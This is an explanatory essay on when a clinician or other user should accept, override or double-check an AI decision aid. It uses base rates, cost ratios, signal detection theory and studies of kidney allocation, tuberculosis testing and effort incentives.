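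Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether an improvement will matter. Suppose a new version of the hospital aid has 99% specificity and unchanged sensitivity. In the referral unit, its accuracy rises from 90% to 94.5%, but the break-even ratio for negatives rises only from 9 to 9.9, so a doctor with R = 20 should still override every negative. Now suppose another version has 99% sensitivity but only 50% specificity. Its accuracy is 74.5%, but only 5 of its 255 negatives are wrong, which raises the break-even ratio to 50. The same doctor should follow both its positives and its negatives. The expected cost of errors is then 350 per 1,000 patients, compared with 500 for treating everyone.

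Sensitivity matters more for negative results because wrong negatives come only from infected patients. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 99% removes nine in ten wrong negatives. Raising specificity adds correct negatives, but when specificity is already 90%, there are few left to add. For positive results, specificity matters more. To reach an NPV of 99.9% with specificity at 90%, the aid would need a sensitivity of about 99.2% on the general ward and 99.9% in the referral unit.

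Very high predictive values are also hard to confirm. If one negative in 1,000 is wrong, there is still about a 5% chance of seeing 3,000 negatives in a row without an error. A doctor who has seen 300 negatives, all correct, has good evidence that the NPV is above 99%, but can't tell whether it is 99.5% or 99.9%. The difference doesn't matter at a cost ratio of 20, but at a ratio of 500 overriding is justified if the NPV is 99.5% and not if it is 99.9%.

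### When false alarms cost more: donor kidneys

In most of the examples so far, a miss is worse than a false alarm. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) studies a decision in which a false alarm is worse than a miss. When an organisation in the United States recovers a kidney from a dead donor, it offers the kidney to compatible patients in order of priority. The kidney deteriorates while the offers continue, and in 2023 nearly 30% of recovered kidneys never reached a patient. The organisation can instead place a kidney out of sequence, which may save a kidney that is hard to place but bypasses patients with higher priority.

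The condition in this study is that someone will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers, and acting means keeping the kidney in sequence. A false alarm is a kidney kept in sequence that nobody accepts in time. Pollack and colleagues give this error a cost of 1 because the kidney may go to waste. A miss is a kidney sent out of sequence that someone would have accepted in time, and they give this error a cost of 0.5 because it is unfair. The cost ratio is therefore 0.5, and the threshold is 1/1.5, or two-thirds. A kidney with a 60% chance of early acceptance should leave the sequence, even though someone would probably have accepted it in time.

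False alarms are the worse error here only because of how the study defines the condition. If the condition were "hard to place" and acting meant sending the kidney out of sequence, R would be 2 and the threshold one-third, but the decision for every kidney would be the same.

Pollack and colleagues used records of 143,821 kidneys from 2016–2019 and 2023–2025, leaving out the years that the pandemic disrupted. They trained their models on 70% of the donors and tested them on 21,574 kidneys from other donors. Patients had accepted 65.5% of the test kidneys within 100 offers. The table's figures for the two fixed policies follow from these counts, and the rest are the study's results.

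| Policy | Accuracy | Average cost per kidney |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every kidney in sequence | 65.5% | 0.345 |
| Send every kidney out of sequence | 34.5% | 0.327 |
| Simple cutoff on a quality score | 74.4% | 0.245 |
| Same quality score, with the threshold at two-thirds | 73.9% | 0.180 |
| Arbitrator | 80.2% | 0.143 |
| XGBoost | 81.5% | 0.131 |

The quality score is a standard index for donor kidneys, and lower scores are better. Under the simple cutoff, a kidney stays in sequence if its score is 85% or less. Pollack and colleagues also converted the score into a probability of early acceptance and kept a kidney in sequence only if that probability was at least two-thirds. This version was slightly less accurate, but its error cost was about a quarter lower because it made fewer of the more serious errors.

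XGBoost, a complex model that is hard to inspect, had the lowest cost. About 88% of the kidneys it recommended keeping in sequence were accepted early, compared with 29% of those it recommended sending out. The threshold of 67% lies between these figures, so a user with no other information should follow the recommendation in both cases.

The choice is much closer for the simple cutoff. Only about 73% of its positives were correct, so its break-even ratio is about 0.37. If the organisation judged bypassing patients to be one-third as bad as a false alarm, instead of half as bad, the threshold would rise to 75%. The organisation should then override every positive from the simple cutoff and send all the kidneys out of sequence. With XGBoost's recommendations as they stand, R would have to fall below about 0.14 before overriding every positive was worthwhile.

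The study's main proposal, the Arbitrator, combines two sets of readable rules. Each rule covers kidneys with particular features and has a 99% confidence interval for their rate of early acceptance. A rule set recommends an action only if the whole interval lies on one side of two-thirds. If neither set recommends an action, or if the two disagree, the Arbitrator refers the kidney for individual review. In the test, the rules settled 93.5% of cases, and XGBoost decided the rest in place of a human reviewer.

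One rule covers kidneys with quality scores between 78.5% and 90.5% and several other features. Its interval for the probability of early acceptance runs from 49.9% to 66.3%. An aid that reported the more likely outcome would almost always predict early acceptance for these kidneys, but the Arbitrator sends them out of sequence because the interval lies entirely below the two-thirds threshold. The margin is narrow, since a cost ratio of 0.52 instead of 0.5 would put the threshold inside the interval, and the rule would no longer support either action.

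In the study's test set, 2,738 kidneys had acceptable quality scores but were discarded. The Arbitrator would have sent 1,920 of them (70%) out of sequence, and Pollack and colleagues suggest that as many patients could have received a kidney. This is an upper limit, because the study is retrospective and nobody knows how many of those kidneys would have been transplanted if sent out of sequence. The study also had no human users, so it can't show whether staff would accept the recommendations.

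The base rate in this study has also changed enough to affect what to do without a model. In 2016–2019, 71.8% of kidneys were accepted early, which is above the threshold and favours keeping them all in sequence. In 2023–2025 the figure was 57.8%, which favours sending them all out of sequence. In practice no organisation could do that and keep the same costs, because the cost of 0.5 is for bypassing the order of priority in one case, and if every kidney bypassed it there would be no order left. Treating everyone in the hospital example is similarly limited because it assumes the hospital has enough beds, drugs and staff.

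### Is an aid useless if its user always overrides it in one direction?

A doctor who accepts every positive result from the aid and overrides every negative one treats everyone. The objection to this policy is that it makes the aid useless, because the doctor could have treated everyone without it.

The aid is useless for that decision. In the referral unit at R = 20, the cost is 500 per 1,000 patients with or without the aid, so any money spent on it is wasted. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* applies the same principle to ordering tests: a test isn't worth doing if every possible result would leave the patient on the same side of the threshold.

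But the conclusion holds only for users with the same patients and the same stakes. A doctor in the same unit with a cost ratio of 5 has a threshold of 16.7% and should follow both positive and negative recommendations, at a cost of 300 compared with 500 for treating everyone. Even at R = 20, a negative result lowers the probability of infection from 50% to 10%, and other reassuring evidence about the patient could then bring it below the 4.8% threshold.

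An aid can also help with a decision other than the one it appears to address. Some radiology software alerts clinicians to scans that may need urgent attention. Under a US rule in the Federal Register (2020), this software runs alongside the standard of care, which "remains the default option for all cases". According to the text of the regulation on FindLaw, the software does not remove any case from the reading queue. If the decision is whether to read a scan, radiologists override every negative, because they read all the scans. The benefit is that they read the urgent ones sooner. To judge whether such software is worthwhile, a hospital would have to compare the harm avoided by earlier reading with the harm caused when false alerts delay other patients' scans.

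## How much contrary evidence should a person need before overriding?

So far the doctor has known only the aid's recommendation, the base rate and the costs of errors, so every patient with the same recommendation has received the same decision. A doctor who examines the patient may also find that the patient looks much sicker than the records suggest, or has an obvious harmless reason for a fever. Such evidence can justify overriding the aid for one patient and following it for the next. It can also justify overrides in both directions on the same ward, which the recommendation alone never does.

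The doctor's own evidence enters the odds rule as one more likelihood ratio. The doctor should treat when:

base-rate odds × aid's likelihood ratio × doctor's likelihood ratio × R > 1

On the general ward at R = 20, the product of the other three factors is 20/81 after a negative recommendation and 20 after a positive one. The doctor therefore needs evidence favouring infection by more than 4.05 to 1 (81/20) to override a negative recommendation, and evidence against infection by more than 20 to 1 to override a positive one.

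| Cost ratio (R) | To override a negative, evidence for infection must exceed | To override a positive, evidence against infection must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 9 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 20 | 4.05 to 1 | 20 to 1 |

If both kinds of error are equally costly, the doctor can override a positive result on any evidence that, on balance, makes infection less likely, because a positive result leaves a 50% chance of infection. A negative result leaves odds of 81 to 1 against infection, so the doctor needs evidence strong enough to make infection more likely than not.

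The rarity of infection on the ward makes the aid's negatives hard to override and its positives easy to override, while the high cost of a miss has the opposite effect. At R = 9 the two effects cancel exactly, since there are nine uninfected patients for every infected one. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes the same conflict for airport baggage screeners and for radiologists who read mammograms. The rarity of bombs and tumours is a reason to demand strong evidence, but missing one can be disastrous, which is a reason to act on weak evidence.

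Evidence of 4 to 1 is fairly common in medicine. For example, an abnormal exercise test has a likelihood ratio of 4.7 for coronary artery disease. Evidence of 20 to 1 is much rarer. A history of heavy smoking is evidence of about that strength for obstructive airway disease. So at R = 20, a doctor will have good reason to override a negative more often than a positive.

Sometimes the doctor learns something about the aid instead of the patient, for example that the laboratory mixed up the blood samples the aid relied on. The aid's likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and the doctor should ignore its recommendation. On the general ward, that leaves a 10% chance of infection, which is above the action threshold of 4.8%. The doctor should therefore treat the patient if the aid's negative result was based on the wrong blood sample, even without any sign of infection.

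### Signal detection theory

How often a doctor has strong enough evidence to override depends on how well the doctor can tell infected patients from uninfected ones. Signal detection theory gives a way to calculate this. Landy traces the theory to work published in 1954, and researchers now use it to study hearing, vision, memory and the reading of medical images.

The theory represents everything the doctor notices as a single number, x, which measures how strongly the evidence points to infection. Infected patients usually have higher values than uninfected ones, but some infected patients look well and some uninfected patients look ill. In the standard version, x follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with the same spread in each group. The scale is arbitrary, so we can set the uninfected patients' average to 0 and their standard deviation to 1. The infected patients' average is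 then d' ("d prime"), which measures how far apart the two curves are.

If d' is 0, the doctor can't tell the groups apart. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe a d' of 5 as nearly perfect. Suppose the doctor's d' is 1.5. The doctor would classify about 77% of each group correctly without the aid by drawing the line halfway between the two averages. The aid classifies 90% of each group correctly, which corresponds to a d' of about 2.56.

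The doctor needs a criterion, which is the value of x above which to treat. The best criterion follows from the heights of the two curves, because the likelihood ratio of a given x is the height of the infected curve at that point divided by the height of the uninfected one. The heights are proportional to e^(−(x − d')²/2) and e^(−x²/2), and dividing the first by the second gives:

likelihood ratio = e^(d'x − d'²/2)

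This ratio rises steadily with x, so any required strength of evidence corresponds to a single point on the scale. If L is the required likelihood ratio, setting the expression equal to L and taking natural logarithms gives:

criterion = d'/2 + (ln L)/d'

After a negative result, L is 4.05 and the criterion is 0.75 + 1.40/1.5 = 1.68. The doctor should treat only if x is above that, meaning the patient looks sicker than the average infected patient, whose x is 1.5. After a positive result, L is 1/20 and the criterion is 0.75 − 3.00/1.5 = −1.25. The doctor should withhold treatment only if x is below that, meaning the patient looks healthier than about nine in ten uninfected patients.

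In Landy's version of the formula, the base rate and the payoffs have separate, additive effects on the criterion. On the general ward, the low base rate raises both criteria by about 1.5 and the cost of a miss lowers both by 2.0. The aid's recommendation then raises the criterion by about 1.5 after a negative and lowers it by about 1.5 after a positive. Changing the payoffs therefore moves both criteria by the same amount, and the gap between them depends only on the quality of the aid and of the doctor's own judgement.

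### Most justified overrides of a negative turn out to be unnecessary

The areas under the curves beyond each criterion give the number of overrides. Of every 1,000 patients, 820 have a negative result, and the doctor overrides about 42 of these. About 4 of the 42 have the infection, out of the 10 infected patients the aid missed, and the other 37 or 38 receive a drug they don't need. The doctor also overrides about 10 of the 180 positive results, nearly all of them false alarms. Overriding a positive result denies treatment to an infected patient only about once in every 3,700 patients.

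The expected cost falls from 290 to about 238, and accuracy falls from 90% to about 87.6%. Nearly all the saving comes from overriding negatives. This catches four infections, which saves about 86, but adds about 37 in unnecessary treatment, for a net saving of 48. Overriding positives saves only about 4.

A hospital that audited these decisions would find that nine in ten overrides of negatives had been wrong, while almost every override of a positive had been right. It might conclude that its doctors should stop overriding negatives, and lose most of the benefit. A doctor who follows the rule will produce this record. At the criterion, the chance of infection is 4.8%, so 20 of every 21 patients treated there are uninfected. The hospital has to judge the share of correct overrides against the cost ratio. At R = 20, one correct override makes up for as many as 20 wrong ones.

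Simpler ways of combining a doctor's judgement with an aid's do worse. The third row of the table below adapts a rule under which a decision is negative only if both parties say no. Bartlett and McCarley, who credit that rule to Pollack and Madans (1964), also describe one under which the better judge always decides, which here means always following the aid.

| Rule on the general ward, R = 20 | Cost per 1,000 patients | Accuracy |
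|---|---|---|
| Always follow the aid | 290 | 90% |
| Ignore the aid and use only the doctor's evidence | 572 | 62% |
| Treat if either the aid or the doctor's evidence points to infection | 319 | 72% |
| Override so as to make the fewest errors | 625 | 95% |
| Override so as to minimise cost | 238 | 88% |

Even for a dangerous disease, treating whenever the doctor suspects infection or the aid reports it has a higher expected cost than following the aid. This policy lets the doctor override a negative on any evidence that leans towards infection, when the evidence should favour infection by at least 4.05 to 1. The rule with the fewest errors has the highest expected cost of all. It uses the criteria for R = 1, which are 3.68 after a negative and 0.75 after a positive, so the doctor overrides half the positives, including about 20 that were correct, and almost none of the negatives.

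Every doctor needs equally strong evidence to justify an override, but better doctors will have it more often. A doctor with a d' of 0.5 should override about one negative per 1,000 patients and almost never a positive, so the saving is negligible. A doctor with a d' of 2.5, close to the aid's own, should override about 36 negatives and nearly 50 positives. Overriding those negatives catches seven or eight of the ten missed infections, and the two kinds of override together reduce the cost to about 134. To work out how often its staff should override the aid, a hospital therefore needs to know how well they judge patients without it.

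Private evidence also changes the policy for the referral unit. At R = 20, a doctor with no other information should treat everyone there, so the aid doesn't affect the decision. A doctor with a d' of 1.5 should still treat after a negative by default, but should accept the negative if the patient's appearance is evidence against infection by more than 2.2 to 1. This spares about 269 patients per 1,000 from treatment, about 5 of whom have the infection. The cost of errors is about 336, compared with 477 if the same doctor works without the aid and 500 if everyone is treated. The aid helps this doctor because a negative and the doctor's impression are often reassuring enough together, though usually not separately.

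### Criteria that depend on a cue

Psychologists were studying decisions of this kind by the 1960s. *Influence of Correlated Visual Cues on Auditory Signal Detection* (Kinchla, Townsend and colleagues, 1965) describes an experiment in which twelve people listened to noise and had to say which of two intervals contained a faint tone. One of two lights came on before each trial. For nine days the lights carried no information. Then, without announcement, the tone began to fall in the first interval on 75% of trials with one light and 25% with the other.

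The listeners came to choose the first interval on roughly two-thirds of trials after one light and one-third after the other. Their ability to hear the tone did not differ consistently between the lights. In effect, they held two biases and switched between them from trial to trial. In a second experiment, ten people completed 360 trials a day for 20 days with three lights. All ten favored the more likely interval, but none always chose it when unsure, although doing so would have given the most correct answers.

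Kinchla and colleagues used a simpler theory than the one above. It assumes that a listener either clearly hears the tone or has to guess. Their results therefore support separate biases for separate cues, but they don't show that evidence follows bell curves. Murrell (1977) studied a related visual problem in *Combination of evidence in a probabilistic visual search and detection task*.

The rule took its present form in 1985, when Robinson and Sorkin published the contingent criterion model of computer-assisted detection. In this model the aid gives its judgement first, and the person then examines the evidence with a lenient criterion if the aid reported a signal and a strict one if it did not. Bartlett and McCarley explain that the best criterion in each case depends on the aid's predictive value. Their formula assumes that both errors are equally bad, so it gives the required ratios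 in the first row of the table of cost ratios, 81 to 1 and 1 to 1. Landy's formula includes an additional term for unequal costs. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the same calculation but measures the criterion from the midpoint between the curves, which would turn 1.68 and −1.25 into 0.93 and −2.00.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed flight decks, automated factories and power plant control rooms as systems in which an automatic monitor alerts a human one. A pilot or plant operator has instruments to look at as well as an alarm, and so, like the doctor, must weigh the alarm against the instrument readings.

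The calculation assumes that a recommendation changes the doctor's criterion but not d'. *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal* (2017) supports this assumption for perception, since a simulation that shifted only the criterion reproduced the effects of cues on people's judgements of tilted patterns. But *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* (2026), like several earlier experiments, found a lower d' when a cue told people what to expect than when the cue was neutral. If doctors are similar, a cost of 238 is somewhat too low, and more so because people usually shift their criteria less than they should.

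### When the person and the aid use the same evidence

Multiplying the likelihood ratios also assumes that the doctor's evidence is independent of the aid's recommendation among infected patients, and likewise among uninfected ones. For example, infected patients whom the aid misses should look just as sick to the doctor as those it catches. This assumption may hold if the aid uses laboratory results and the doctor judges how the patient looks, but it fails if both rely on the patient's temperature.

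Independent evidence can change a probability substantially. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. The doctor and the aid each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from one of them raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but independent flags from both raise it to 83.1%. If the doctor relied only on the same features as the aid and used them in the same way, the probability would stay at 6.5% after the second flag.

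The hospital example shows how partial overlap affects an override. Suppose the aid computes a score that also follows two bell curves, one for infected patients and one for uninfected patients, and gives a positive when the score is above its cutoff. Suppose the score and the doctor's evidence have a correlation of 0.5 within each group. The infected patients whom the aid misses then mostly look well to the doctor too. Their average x is about 0.6, compared with 1.5 for all infected patients.

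For a patient with a negative result, evidence that seems to favour infection by 4.05 to 1 then amounts to only about 3 to 1. To reach a true 4.05 to 1, the doctor needs evidence that would count as nearly 9 to 1 if it were independent, so the criterion rises from 1.68 to about 2.2. Overriding a positive result becomes even harder, because evidence of 20 to 1 against infection shrinks to about 5.5 to 1.

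Now suppose the doctor overlooks the overlap and keeps the original criteria. Overriding the aid's negative results then catches only about one missed infection per 1,000 patients, instead of four, and leads to about 25 unnecessary treatments. The total cost is slightly above 290, so the doctor does no better than by always following the aid. This one mistake removes all the benefit of using the doctor's evidence, even though the evidence is no worse than before.

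Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect, and in their model it can do more damage than in the hospital example. They imagine a large pool of equally informative clues, some available only to the person, some only to the aid and some to both. The overlap is the share of the aid's clues that the person already has. A person who allows for the overlap correctly never does worse with the aid than without it, though the aid helps less as the overlap grows. But people count the shared clues twice if they treat the two sources as independent.

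In their model, a person who double-counts always gains from the aid if the overlap is below one half. Above one half, a weak aid makes the person's decisions worse than having no aid. For example, if the person's own clues are as informative as the background knowledge about such cases and the overlap is 0.67, the aid does harm unless its information is at least 0.68 times as precise as the person's. If the overlap is above 0.75, a person who double-counts while using the aid never outperforms both the person alone and the aid alone, however good the aid is.

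These limits shouldn't be applied to a ward, because the model is about estimating a quantity on a continuous scale, with a penalty equal to the square of the error, rather than deciding whether to treat. The double-counting still occurs in treatment decisions, but the figure of one half may not hold. Amin and colleagues also argue that the overlap in a given field should stay roughly constant as aids improve, as long as new versions draw on the same kinds of data. This assumes that a better aid picks up additional clues at random, and they leave measuring the overlap in real settings to future work.

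A hospital with good records could avoid the independence assumption by taking only patients with a negative result from the aid and comparing how often a finding occurs in those who were infected and those who weren't. A likelihood ratio calculated within that group already accounts for any information the doctor and the aid share. However, the aid misses only 10 infections per 1,000 patients on the general ward, so the hospital would have to follow about 10,000 patients to study 100 missed infections.

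Without such records, the doctor can at least check whether the aid's data included the finding. A high temperature in the patient's chart deserves little extra weight, because the aid gave a negative result with that temperature already in its data. It may still deserve some, because a feverish patient with a negative result is more likely to have been close to the aid's cutoff. A relative's report that the patient became confused overnight can count for much more if nobody has entered it in the chart yet.

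## When is it better to check first than to accept or override?

So far the doctor has decided using the evidence already at hand, but a doctor can often get more evidence first, for example by ordering a blood culture or asking a colleague to examine the patient. A check takes time and money, and it may harm the patient. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer work out when testing is worthwhile, using two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and base the decision on the result.

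### Deriving the two thresholds

Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, gets both thresholds by comparing the expected costs of the three strategies. Let the net cost of a false alarm be 1 unit, so that the net cost of a miss is R. Let p be the probability of infection before the test, Se and Sp the test's sensitivity and specificity, and c the cost of the test in the same units. The expected costs per patient are:

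Not treating: pR

Treating: 1 − p

Testing and following the result: p(1 − Se)R + (1 − p)(1 − Sp) + c

In the last line, the first term is the cost of infections the test misses, and the second is the cost of treating uninfected patients who test positive. Every tested patient also incurs c.

At the testing threshold, not treating costs the same as testing:

pR = p(1 − Se)R + (1 − p)(1 − Sp) + c

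Subtracting p(1 − Se)R from both sides leaves p × Se × R on the left. Collecting the terms in p then gives:

testing threshold = (1 − Sp + c) / (Se × R + 1 − Sp)

At the test-treatment threshold, treating costs the same as testing:

1 − p = p(1 − Se)R + (1 − p)(1 − Sp) + c

Subtracting (1 − p)(1 − Sp) from both sides leaves (1 − p)Sp on the left, and so:

test-treatment threshold = (Sp − c) / ((1 − Se) × R + Sp)

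A larger c raises the first threshold and lowers the second, so the test suits a narrower range of patients. Böttcher and Felder (2025) derive equivalent formulas in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* and include harm to the patient in the cost of the test. They also show that a test is most valuable when p equals the action threshold, where the doctor is undecided between treating and not treating. Its value at that point, before subtracting c, is (Se + Sp − 1) × R/(1 + R) in the units used here. At R = 20, a perfect test is worth at most 0.95 times the cost of a false alarm, and a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity is worth at most 0.76 times that cost. No patient should have a test that costs more than its maximum value.

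Half of this calculation is much older than the medical literature. Böttcher and Felder trace it to Peirce, who in 1884 calculated the value of tornado forecasts as the profits from correct predictions minus the losses from false ones. His formula has no counterpart to the upper threshold because he considered only places where tornadoes are unlikely and people take no precautions by default.

Doctors may also consider a test's downsides other than its price. A prostate biopsy can cause pain, bleeding and infection, and a doctor may dread ordering one unnecessarily. In the model from *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2015), stronger feelings about the harm of a test raise the testing threshold and lower the treatment threshold, as a larger c does.

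### When is the aid worth consulting?

The hospital aid can itself be the test. Suppose consulting it costs nothing. With 90% sensitivity and specificity and R = 20, the testing threshold is 0.1/18.1, or 0.55%, and the test-treatment threshold is 0.9/2.9, or 31.0%. The aid can change the doctor's decision only if the base rate is between these thresholds. The general ward's base rate, 10%, is between them. The referral unit's, 50%, is above both, so the doctor there should treat everyone if no other evidence is available.

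de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, explain the edges of the band using Bayes' rule. For a patient exactly at the testing threshold, a positive result raises the probability of disease exactly to the action threshold. For a patient exactly at the test-treatment threshold, a negative result lowers it to the same point. The hospital aid multiplies or divides the odds by 9, and the action threshold at R = 20 is odds of 1 to 20. The edges of the band are therefore odds of 1 to 180 and 9 to 20, which are the same 0.55% and 31.0%.

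Now suppose that consulting the aid takes a few minutes, worth 0.05 of a false alarm. The range of base rates at which consulting it is worthwhile narrows to between 0.83% and 29.3%. In a group of 1,000 patients with a base rate of 0.7%, the aid would catch about 6.3 of the seven infections, saving 126 units, and cause about 99 false alarms. The net saving of about 27 units is less than the 50 units of time spent consulting the aid 1,000 times, so the doctor should leave these patients untreated without consulting it.

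de Rooij and colleagues report real thresholds for tuberculosis in patients with HIV, from a study that Boyles and others published in 2017. Clinicians in South Africa read descriptions of hypothetical patients and said whether they would test, treat or do neither. The researchers inferred an action threshold from these answers and then calculated the two testing thresholds for Xpert MTB/RIF, a rapid molecular test.

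| Patient | Testing threshold | Action threshold | Test-treatment threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable inpatient | 0.08% | 3.4% | 23% |
| Unstable outpatient | 0.92% | 29.1% | 77% |
| Stable outpatient | 6.2% | 74.5% | 96% |
| Stable inpatient | 8.2% | 79.6% | 97% |

The test is the same in every row, so the band changes only with the stakes. If the probability of tuberculosis is 30%, an unstable inpatient should start treatment immediately, while the other three patients should be tested first. These figures leave out the cost of the test. De Rooij and colleagues warn that a scarce or invasive test may not be worth doing for a patient barely above the testing threshold, and that waiting may be better.

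### Checking after the aid has made its recommendation

The same formulas apply when the doctor has seen the aid's recommendation and is considering a further check, except that p is now the probability of infection after the recommendation. Suppose a specialist's review is always right (Se = Sp = 1) and its cost, c, is 0.3 times that of a false alarm. The testing threshold is then c/R, or 1.5%, and the test-treatment threshold is 1 − c, or 70%.

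Since a perfect check prevents every error, it is worth buying whenever the better of the two actions has an expected cost above 0.3.

| | Probability of infection | Better action without a check | Its expected cost | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward, negative | 1.2% | Do not treat | 0.24 | Accept |
| Ward, positive | 50% | Treat | 0.50 | Check |
| Referral unit, negative | 10% | Treat | 0.90 | Check |
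| Referral unit, positive | 90% | Treat | 0.10 | Accept |

On the ward, the doctor should accept the aid's negative results and check its positive ones. In the referral unit, the doctor should do the opposite, even though the aid, the costs and the check are the same in both places.

Which recommendation to check changes because the two groups of patients start from different probabilities. A given result multiplies the odds by the same factor in both groups, and the band for checking is fixed. For patients who start at 10%, a negative result takes the probability below the band and a positive leaves it inside. For patients who start at 50%, a positive result takes it above the band and a negative leaves it inside. The doctor should check whichever recommendation leaves the larger expected loss from error, and can't identify it just from the word "positive" or just from the aid's accuracy.

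In the referral unit, nine in ten patients with a negative result don't need the drug, and a check spares them from taking it. Without a check, the doctor would override the negative and treat, so patients whose infections the aid missed would get the drug anyway.

Repeating the calculation for other base rates gives the full pattern:

| Base rate | After a negative | After a positive |
|---|---|---|
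| Below 0.17% | Do not treat | Do not treat |
| 0.17% to 12% | Do not treat | Check |
| 12% to 21% | Check | Check |
| 21% to 95.5% | Check | Treat |
| Above 95.5% | Treat | Treat |

Between 12% and 21%, the doctor should check every patient, so the aid's recommendation makes no difference. Outside that range and short of the two extremes, the aid is useful because it identifies patients who don't need a check. The costs per 1,000 patients show how much this saves:

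| Policy | General ward | Referral unit |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the aid without checking | 290 | 1,050 |
| Treat everyone | 900 | 500 |
| Check everyone | 300 | 300 |
| Check positives, accept negatives | 254 | 1,150 |
| Check negatives, accept positives | 336 | 200 |

In the referral unit, the aid was useless to a doctor with R = 20 who had no other evidence. When checking is an option, the aid saves 100 units compared with checking everyone, because half the patients can start treatment without a review. But using the ward's policy in the unit would be worse than using any other policy in the table. An instruction such as "always have a person confirm the alerts" can therefore work well in one department but badly in another.

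Böttcher and Felder study the same two policies as ways of combining medical tests. In one, the doctor does a second test only after a positive result and treats only if both are positive. In the other, the doctor does a second test only after a negative result and treats if either is positive. The order of the tests doesn't change which patients are treated, but it does change the cost, because the first result determines who needs the second test. This favours starting with a cheap test that often makes the second unnecessary, which is a good reason to run an automated aid before a human review. In their examples from prostate cancer, colorectal cancer and heart disease, the best policy depends on both the probability of disease and the stakes.

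### When the check can also be wrong

Few reviews are perfect. The next table keeps the cost at 0.3 and R at 20 but lets the reviewer make mistakes.

| Reviewer's sensitivity | Reviewer's specificity | Check if the probability of infection is between |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.5% and 70% |
| 99% | 90% | 2.0% and 55% |
| 95% | 95% | 1.8% and 33% |
| 90% | 99% | 1.7% and 23% |
| 90% | 90% | 2.2% and 21% |

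The reviewer's mistakes narrow the band in which checking is worthwhile, mostly by lowering its upper limit, and missed infections cause most of this narrowing. Without a check, a patient near the top of the band would be treated, so the check helps only if the doctor can safely stop treatment when the reviewer finds no infection. Because a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer must miss very few infections for that to be safe.

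This changes the advice for the ward. After a positive, the probability of infection is 50%. If a reviewer with 95% sensitivity and specificity then finds no infection, the probability is still 5%, just above the action threshold of 4.8%. The doctor should therefore treat regardless of the reviewer's finding, so the review would be pointless even if it were free. A review that costs 0.3 is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches at least 98% of infections, even if they never raise a false alarm. Negatives in the referral unit, which have a 10% probability of infection, remain inside the band for every reviewer in the table.

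The calculation must also use the reviewer's accuracy on the patients who actually reach review. Böttcher and Felder assume independent tests but acknowledge that results may be correlated in practice, which is likely when the reviewer reads the same chart as the aid. Suppose the reviewer catches 95% of infections in general but only 70% of those the aid missed. The top of the band for patients with a negative result is then about 9.4%. In the referral unit, a patient with a negative result still has a 10% chance of infection, so the doctor should skip the review and treat. A new blood test would be more useful to the hospital than a second reading of the old one.

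### Effort as a cost of checking

For many users, the main cost of a check is their own effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work the problem out alone. A correct answer earns a reward and a wrong one incurs a penalty, whoever produced it. Working alone also costs effort. If the person maximises expected payoff, accepting is better when:

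AI's accuracy ≥ person's accuracy − effort / (reward + penalty)

If the reward and the penalty are both 10 and the effort costs 2, the last term is 2/20, or 10 percentage points. A person who would be right 85% of the time should then accept the answer of an AI that is right only 75% of the time, even though the person knows both figures and reasons correctly. Holstein and colleagues conclude that people can have an incentive to rely too much on AI even with perfect information. The term shrinks as the stakes grow, but it reaches zero only if effort costs nothing.

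The model is simpler than the hospital example because it gives every error the same penalty, equivalent to R = 1, and assumes the person's own answer replaces the AI's instead of being combined with it.

The proposed remedy is a bonus for people who work alone and get the right answer. A bonus equal to the effort divided by the person's accuracy exactly cancels the incentive to accept a less accurate AI. In the example, the effort is 2 and the accuracy is 0.85, so the bonus is about 2.35.

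They tested this idea on 180 people recruited online, 60 in each of three groups. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the photograph themselves. Because of the time limit, working on one photograph left less time for the others. The baseline group earned 6p for each correct answer. The second group earned 3p, plus a fixed bonus of 3p for each correct answer they worked out themselves. The third group also earned 3p, plus a targeted bonus of 6p that was available only when the AI's confidence was low. Maximum earnings were £1.80 in every group.

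| | Baseline | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy, all photographs | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people outperform the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI outperforms people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses clearly changed how often people accepted the AI's answer, but the evidence that they changed accuracy is much weaker. Accuracy in each bonus group differed from the baseline by only about one percentage point, or 0.1 standard deviations, though Holstein and colleagues report both differences as highly significant. With 60 people in each group, a difference of 0.09 standard deviations would ordinarily give a t-statistic of about 0.5, but they report 5.04. Their analysis gave more weight to participants with more precise results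 and may have treated those weights as extra participants. By the ordinary calculation, even the gain of over seven points on photographs where people outperform the AI could be due to chance.

The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying average accuracy by the number of photographs completed gives about 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 in the baseline group. These estimates are rough because the accuracy averages are weighted, but they suggest that the extra effort led to slightly better but fewer answers. Participants with the targeted bonus also reported a higher mental load.

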